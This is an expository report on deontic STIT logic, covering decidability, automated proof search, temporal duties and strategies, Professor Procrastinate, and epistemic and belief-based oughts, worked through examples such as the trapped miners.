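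Another solution is to have operators for only some groups. Herzig and Schwarzentruber showed that the problem is NP-complete if the groups form a chain, each one contained in the next. *Fixing Group STIT* (Khaitovich 2023) connects such restrictions with the philosophical objection that not every set of agents is a group. If only a few sets count as groups, the logic needs fewer operators and can become decidable.

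Limiting the number of choices also makes the logic decidable. With three agents who have two choices each, there are only eight combinations, and we can rewrite [G] using □, just as we can rewrite [Jade]. The undecidability result therefore depends on allowing agents any number of choices.

### From algorithms to software

Researchers had used computers for deontic STIT before Lyon and van Berkel's work. In 2005 Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello encoded proof rules for Horty's logic in Athena, a system for writing and checking formal proofs, as part of a project on ethical robots. According to Lyon and van Berkel, the encoding made it possible to verify proofs but didn't include a search that was sure to end. In 2021 Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas published a model-checking algorithm for a variant of Horty's logic with tense operators, in research on autonomous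 vehicles.

| | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arkoudas and colleagues | a proof | whether the proof is correct |
| Shea-Blymyer and Abbas | a model and an obligation | whether the obligation holds in the model |
| Lyon and van Berkel | a formula | a proof or a countermodel |

Model checking is much easier than testing validity, because it concerns one model instead of all of them. For a finite single-moment model, a computer can fill in a table like the ones in this report, working from the atoms up to the whole formula. But somebody must first specify every choice and every ideal world. To check whether Yara may drive, the modeller would have to decide whether any of the worlds where she drives are ideal. Proof search can start from an incomplete description, but its results may depend on what the description leaves out.

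Lyon and van Berkel present their algorithm as pseudocode, an outline that a programmer could turn into software, and say that an important next step is to write and test a theorem prover. They think such methods are better suited to tasks where people need to inspect the reasoning than to decisions that a machine must make quickly. They expect those people to be experts, and note that the proofs may be longer than necessary and may include irrelevant premises. If Yara's knowledge base contains both the fact that walking gets her there in time and the fact that nothing else does, only the second is needed to show that she ought to walk, and a better explanation would leave out the first.

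## What cannot be said within a single moment?

The formulas about Yara's hammer treated her arrival before noon as the result of one choice. Suppose instead that at ten o'clock she can return the hammer or wait, and that if she waits, she can still return it at eleven. There are three histories:

```
  h1          h2    h3
   \            \  /
    \            m2      11:00, return it or keep it
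     \          /
      \        /
          m1             10:00, return it or wait
```

Let r be "the hammer is back by noon", which is true on h1 and h2 and false on h3. At m1, Yara's cells are {h1} and {h2, h3}. If ⊗_y r is true at m1, r must be true on every history in her ideal set. That set consists of whole cells, so it can only be {h1}, and Yara ought to return the hammer at ten. If her ideal set also contains {h2, h3}, the cell for waiting, she has no duty at ten to get the hammer back by noon. Neither result fits a promise that allows her to wait until eleven but not to keep the hammer.

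A correct description of the promise must mention a duty that Yara will have later. Let X mean "at the next moment". Then □(Yara waits → X⊗_y r) means that if she waits at ten, she will have a duty at eleven to get the hammer back by noon.

### Duties that come and go

*A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) gives formulas for several kinds of duty over time. The formula for a deadline a fixed number of steps away has one X for each step. The formula for a promise to do something one day is F⊗_i[i]φ, which means that at some later time i will have a duty to see to φ.

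A borrower may have to pay interest every year until the loan is repaid. Rong and Ding express this with an operator U, where U(φ, ψ) means that ψ is true now or later and φ is true at every time before that. If p is "the interest is paid" and q is "the loan is repaid", the duty is U(⊗_i[i]p, q). They print the two parts in the opposite order, which doesn't match their definition of U. The formula also implies that the loan will be repaid, so it is false of a borrower who never repays, even though that borrower owes interest for ever. We can correct this by adding "or the duty to pay interest never ends".

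Later moments are also necessary for creating and cancelling duties. Within a single moment, every duty is settled, so nobody can change one. Yet people take on duties whenever they make a promise or buy something. Rong and Ding connect this with the concept of legal power in the work of the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. If Ben has offered Ann his phone at a certain price, she has the power to make this true by accepting:

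◇[Ann]X(⊗_Ann[Ann](Ann pays) ∧ ⊗_Ben[Ben](Ben hands over the phone))

They acknowledge that ◇ normally expresses physical possibility, while a legal power differs from the physical ability to do the act that exercises it.

### Plans

Some promises require a series of acts. Ben is away for three days, and Ann has promised to water his plants on at least two of them. On the first day, no choice of hers guarantees two waterings, because she could still stop after one. By "ought implies can", she has no duty that day to see to it that the plants get watered twice. A separate duty for each day would be too strict, since she may skip any one day.

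In his 2001 book, Horty handles such cases with strategies. A strategy assigns one of the agent's choices to each moment the agent might reach by following it. "Water on the first day, skip the second, water on the third" is a strategy for Ann. A strategy admits the histories on which the agent follows it. An agent has the strategic ability to see to φ if some strategy of the agent's admits only histories on which φ is true. Ann can therefore see to two waterings strategically, though not by any single choice. The same definition covers Belnap's runner, who finishes a mile by continuing to run.

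A strategic ought is based on comparing strategies instead of choices. The agent ought to see to whatever every optimal strategy guarantees. Yara has two optimal strategies, to return the hammer at ten or to wait and return it at eleven. Both get it back by noon, so she has a strategic duty to return it by then, but no duty to return it at ten.

Horty defines strategies relative to a field, which is the set of moments under consideration. The field starts at the present moment and has no gaps. If it contains only the present moment, strategies are just choices, and the strategic ought is the same as the ordinary ought.

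### Professor Procrastinate

The size of the field matters in a case that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986. Someone asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, although nothing prevents him. It would then have been better to decline, so that somebody else could do it. With some illustrative values, the histories are:

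| Now | Later | Value |
|---|---|---|
| accepts | writes the review | 10 |
| accepts | doesn't write it | 0 |
| declines | – | 5 |

At the moment of the invitation, the values are the same as in the gambling case, so the professor may either accept or decline under the dominance ought. But a model of that moment alone can't show that the gambler's result depends on a coin, while the professor's depends on his own later actions.

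If the field includes the later moment, the professor has three strategies: accept and write (worth 10), accept and not write (0), or decline (5). Only the first is optimal, so he ought to accept and write, and therefore he ought to accept. This agrees with possibilism, the view that people should do their part in the best course of action open to them over time. An actualist replies that he ought to decline, because what matters is what he would actually do, and if he accepts he won't write.

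The conditional ought from the discussion of Chisholm's puzzle produces the actualist's answer. If we set aside the history on which he accepts and writes the review, declining is better (5 against 0). If we set aside the one on which he accepts and doesn't write it, accepting is better (10 against 5). So he ought to decline on the condition that he wouldn't write the review, and ought to accept on the condition that he would. Changing the field doesn't produce this answer, since the smaller field gives no duty and the larger one gives a duty to accept.

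Both conditional oughts hold together, and actualists and possibilists can accept both. They disagree about whether his future laziness counts as a fixed condition when he decides now, and the logic makes this question precise but doesn't settle it. Treating the laziness as fixed lets him escape a duty through his own fault, but ignoring it gives him a duty to accept even though accepting will lead to the worst result.

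### How to put time back

Lorini's temporal logic uses models with many moments. R_□ still relates the worlds of one moment to each other, and a new relation R_G links each world to the later worlds on the same history. Gφ is true at w if φ is true at all these later worlds, and Hφ is true at w if φ is true at all earlier worlds on that history. Every history continues forever.

The main new requirement is that agents have no choice between undivided histories. Lorini expresses it with a relation R_Agt, which holds between two worlds of a moment when every agent makes the same choice at both:

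R_G ∘ R_□ ⊆ R_Agt ∘ R_G

The symbol ∘ means taking one step and then another. If v is later than w, and u belongs to the same moment as v, the condition requires a world z in the past of u where everybody chooses as they do at w.

In Yara's case, let w₂ and w₃ be the worlds of h2 and h3 at ten o'clock, and v₂ and v₃ their worlds at eleven. Since v₂ is later than w₂ and belongs to the same moment as v₃, some world in the past of v₃ must lie in the same cell as w₂. The only such world is w₃. So Yara can't choose at ten between returning the hammer at eleven and keeping it.

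The matching axiom is:

F◇φ → ⟨Agt⟩Fφ

The language needs an operator for all agents together, ⟨Agt⟩, to state the axiom that if φ will be possible at some later moment, then the agents' present choices leave it open that φ will be true later. ⟨Agt⟩ means "at some world where everybody makes the same choices as here".

The condition also ensures that moments form a tree. Suppose moments a and b both come before a moment c. Then some world in b is earlier than a world u in c. Some world in a is also earlier than a world in c, so by the condition, a world in a is earlier than u itself. The two earlier worlds lie on the same history, so either a and b are the same moment or one comes before the other.

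No moment may lie in its own future. Lorini's system enforces this with a rule instead of an axiom. If φ follows from the supposition that some atom p, which doesn't occur in φ, is false throughout the present moment but true at all earlier and later times, the rule lets us derive φ without that supposition. The supposition is harmless because we can choose where p is true without affecting φ, but it would be contradictory if the present moment lay in its own future.

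Lorini expresses duties in this logic with atoms that mean "a violation has occurred". *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* instead adds the operator ⊗_i, with a separate ideal set for each agent at each moment. These sets satisfy the same conditions as in a single-moment model. Van Berkel and Lyon proved that every valid formula of this language can be derived from Lorini's axioms and the axioms for ⊗_i.

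### Two values are not enough

At a single moment, the values 0 and 1 are enough to represent any pattern of duties in a finite model. Van Berkel and Lyon argue that these two values cause problems over time if, as Horty proposed, each history keeps the same value throughout.

The thesis by van Berkel illustrates this by extending the story of John and Paul, who each ought to try to make up and succeed only if both do. If they succeed, each ought later to thank the other. If they don't, each ought later to get help from friends. All of these are deliberative obligations, so it must be possible to break them. With only two values, this story is impossible:

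1. If all histories through a moment have the same value, no choice is better than another, so nobody has a deliberative obligation. The same is true of all later moments, because the histories through them are a subset of these.
2. Suppose that every history on which both friends try has value 1. Then they have no deliberative obligation to thank each other.
3. Suppose instead that one of these histories has value 0. Since each friend ought to try, trying must be at least as good as not trying whatever the other does. So every history on which only one tries has value 0. The histories on which neither tries can't be better than these, so they also have value 0.
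4. By step 1, nobody then has a deliberative obligation to get help after a failure.

The axioms allow John and Paul's story, so they don't capture everything that is valid in two-valued models of this kind.

More values make the story possible. For example:

| | At least one does the later duty | Neither does |
|---|---|---|
| **Both tried** | 6 | 5 |
| **One tried** | 4 | 3 |
| **Neither tried** | 2 | 1 |

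Van Berkel uses the numbers 4 and 3 after a success and 2 and 1 after any failure, but John has no duty to try under these numbers. If Paul doesn't try, John might get 1 by trying and 2 by not trying, so trying doesn't dominate not trying.

Van Berkel conjectures that the axioms are complete if the values of histories can be any natural numbers. The following formula is a counterexample, since it is consistent with the axioms but never true in such a model:

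□(δ ∧ Gδ), where δ is ⊗_ip ∧ ◇¬p

The formula means that i has a deliberative obligation at this moment and at every later moment, whatever happens. With ideal sets, it is true in an endless tree with one right and one wrong choice at each moment. If histories have natural numbers as values instead, every history after the wrong choice must be worth no more than any history after the right one. The histories after the wrong choice therefore have values in a finite range. Each later duty divides such a range into a lower and a higher part, and both parts need at least two different values for the duties still to come. After finitely many divisions, too few values remain. Real numbers avoid the problem in this tree because an interval can always be divided again.

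### Which temporal logics are decidable?

Van Berkel and Lyon left open whether Lorini's logic and their own extension of it are decidable, and van Berkel's thesis still listed both questions as open in 2023. Other versions are known to be decidable:

| Logic | Time | Duties | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorini | past and future | no operator | open in 2023 |
| *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* | past and future | yes | open in 2023 |
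| Temporal STIT without [Agt] | separate steps, future only | no | yes |
| Rong and Ding | separate steps, future only | yes | yes |

Rong and Ding report the third result, which other researchers obtained using automata. The problem is 2-EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed to solve it can grow as an exponential of an exponential of the formula's length.

Rong and Ding's own logic has X, U, operators for duties and the operator for all agents together. They number the stages of each history 0, 1, 2 and so on, and impose the usual conditions on cells and ideal sets at each stage. To prove completeness, they reduce a very large model to a finite one that preserves the formula in question, which they then turn into a model of the intended kind. Decidability follows from the same construction. Van Berkel had asked whether some other version of temporal deontic STIT might be decidable, and this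 one is, although it has no operators for the past.

### Not knowing which moment it is

Ignorance raises a different difficulty. Suppose Ann bets on a coin at the same moment that Ben decides which side faces up. One moment is enough to represent this case. Heads and tails are two states for Ann, and none of her choices guarantees a win.

Now suppose that Ben put the coin under a cup an hour ago. If it shows heads, then heads is already settled, although Ann doesn't know it. We need two moments, one for each side of the coin. Let a win be worth 10, a loss 0 and not betting 5:

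| | Moment m_H: the coin shows heads | Moment m_T: the coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann bets on heads** | 10 | 0 |
| **Ann bets on tails** | 0 | 10 |
| **Ann doesn't bet** | 5 | 5 |

Betting on heads guarantees a win at m_H, and betting on tails guarantees one at m_T. So ◇[Ann](Ann wins) is true at both moments, and the dominance ought requires her to win. This is strange advice, because she doesn't know how to follow it.

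To describe what Ann knows, we add an operator K, where K_iφ is true at a world if φ is true at every world that agent i can't distinguish from it. Ann knows which bet she is making, but she can't distinguish betting on heads at m_H from betting on heads at m_T. So K_Ann(Ann wins) is false at every world, and ◇K_Ann(Ann wins) is false too. Ann has a choice that guarantees a win, but no choice would let her know that she wins. She does know that she ought to win, since this is true at both moments.

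We could fit the example into one moment by treating the coin as another agent. Neither bet would then guarantee a win, and Ann would have no duty to win, which is reasonable for somebody who can't see the coin. But the model would no longer represent that the coin has already landed or that one particular bet is right.

### Comparing types of action

John Horty and Eric Pacuit's *Action Types in STIT Semantics* (2017) labels choices with action types that can recur at different moments. "Bet on heads" is the same type of action at m_H and m_T, although it wins at one and loses at the other. An agent can bring about φ in the stronger, knowing sense only if some available type guarantees φ at every moment the agent can't rule out. No type guarantees a win at both m_H and m_T, so Ann lacks this ability.

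Horty's *Epistemic Oughts in Stit Semantics* (2019) uses types to define duties as well. One type dominates another if it is never worse at the moments the agent can't rule out, and is sometimes better. The agent ought to see to whatever the optimal types guarantee at all these moments. In the table, no row dominates another, so Ann may bet on either side or not bet. If not betting were worth 0, both bets would dominate it. Ann would then have a duty to bet, but not on a particular side.

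*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* includes a similar "subjective" ought that doesn't need labels. A choice's counterpart at another moment is the set of worlds at that moment that the agent can't distinguish from worlds in the choice.

### Adding beliefs

The same logic has a third kind of ought, based on probabilities. For each choice K, we consider the worlds in K and in its counterparts at the moments that i can't rule out:

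EU(K) = the sum, over these worlds v, of P(v | i does K) × val(v)

P(v | i does K) is the probability that agent i gives to v, assuming that i makes choice K. The agent ought to see to whatever is guaranteed by all the choices with the highest expected value and by their counterparts.

If Ann thinks heads and tails are equally likely, all three of her choices have an expected value of 5, and she may do any of them. If she gives heads a probability of 0.6, betting on heads has an expected value of 6, betting on tails 4 and not betting 5, so she ought to bet on heads even if the coin shows tails.

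Abarca and Broersen's own example is a doctor who must decide whether to give a patient an anaesthetic. It is safe if the patient hasn't eaten and fatal otherwise. Because of a mistake in the chart, the doctor gives a probability of 0.9 to the patient's not having eaten. Success is worth 1, death −1, and withholding the anaesthetic 0. The patient has in fact eaten, so the three oughts disagree:

- Objectively, the doctor ought to withhold the anaesthetic.
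- Subjectively, neither choice dominates, so the doctor has no duty either way.
- Given the doctor's beliefs, the doctor ought to give it, because its expected value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The doctor causes the patient's death but does what the belief-based ought requires, which Abarca and Broersen regard as a good reason to excuse the doctor.

Controversially, the definition lets the probabilities depend on the choice itself. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the belief-based ought requires you to take only the closed box, whereas the dominance ought does not. Abarca and Broersen give a version of the hospital case in which the subjective ought requires the doctor to give the anaesthetic and the belief-based ought requires the doctor to withhold it, because the doctor thinks the patient is much less likely to have an empty stomach if the anaesthetic is given. To avoid such results, a modeller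 must require that an agent's choice leave the probabilities of past events unchanged.

Abarca and Broersen prove that the logic is complete and decidable, but they prove this for models that may use separate values for the three oughts. In this logic, an agent has a belief-based duty only if the agent can make a choice and thereby know that the duty is fulfilled. Ann therefore never has a belief-based duty to win.

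### The miners again

The three oughts also disagree about the ten trapped miners. Since their location is already settled, we need a moment for each possibility:

| | The miners are in A | The miners are in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Block A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Block B** | 0 | 10 |
| **Block neither** | 9 | 9 |

Objectively, the rescuers ought to block the shaft where the miners are. If we instead compare types of action, no row dominates another, so all three choices are permitted, including the two that risk ten lives to save one.

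When beliefs are included, what the rescuers ought to do depends on the probability q that the miners are in A. The expected value is 10q for blocking A, 10(1 − q) for blocking B, and 9 for blocking neither. The rescuers ought to block neither if q is between 0.1 and 0.9, but they ought to block A if q is 0.95. The pessimistic ranking does not use probabilities, so blocking neither ranks highest even when q is 0.95.

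The puzzle comes from an argument that seems valid. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A. If they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. They are in one or the other, so the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. If "ought" is objective throughout, the premises and the conclusion are true, and the rescuers know the conclusion. If "ought" is belief-based and q is 0.5, neither conditional premise holds as a settled rule, because the rescuers ought to block neither shaft wherever the miners are. The argument seems to refute the advice to block neither only if we change the meaning of "ought" halfway through.

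Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, applies a different logic to the miners case. It is based partly on STIT but represents actions directly, by how they change what an agent considers possible. In this logic, an agent ought to perform the action with the highest average value over the worlds the agent would consider possible after it. With one such world for each possible location of the miners, blocking either shaft averages 5 and blocking neither averages 9, so the rescuers ought to block neither.

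Cignarale counts these worlds as equally likely and leaves probabilities for future work. The result can therefore depend on irrelevant details of the model. If we split the world where the miners are in A into nineteen worlds that differ only in the weather, and keep a single world where they are in B, blocking A averages 9.5 and becomes obligatory. The logic also leaves out simultaneous actions by several agents, which a single-moment STIT model represents well.

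### Plans under ignorance

Time and ignorance interact when an agent can find something out before acting. Suppose Ann can pay 1 to look under the cup before she bets. If she looks and then bets on the side she sees, she gets 9 at either moment, just as blocking neither shaft saves nine miners. This plan doesn't dominate an immediate bet on heads, which might win 10, but it has a higher expected value if the two sides are equally likely.

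Here the definition of a strategy must also require the same type of action at moments Ann can't tell apart. "Bet on heads at m_H and on tails at m_T" assigns a choice to each moment and would always win without her looking, but it can't guide her because she doesn't know which moment she is in. A strategy can prescribe different bets only after she has looked.
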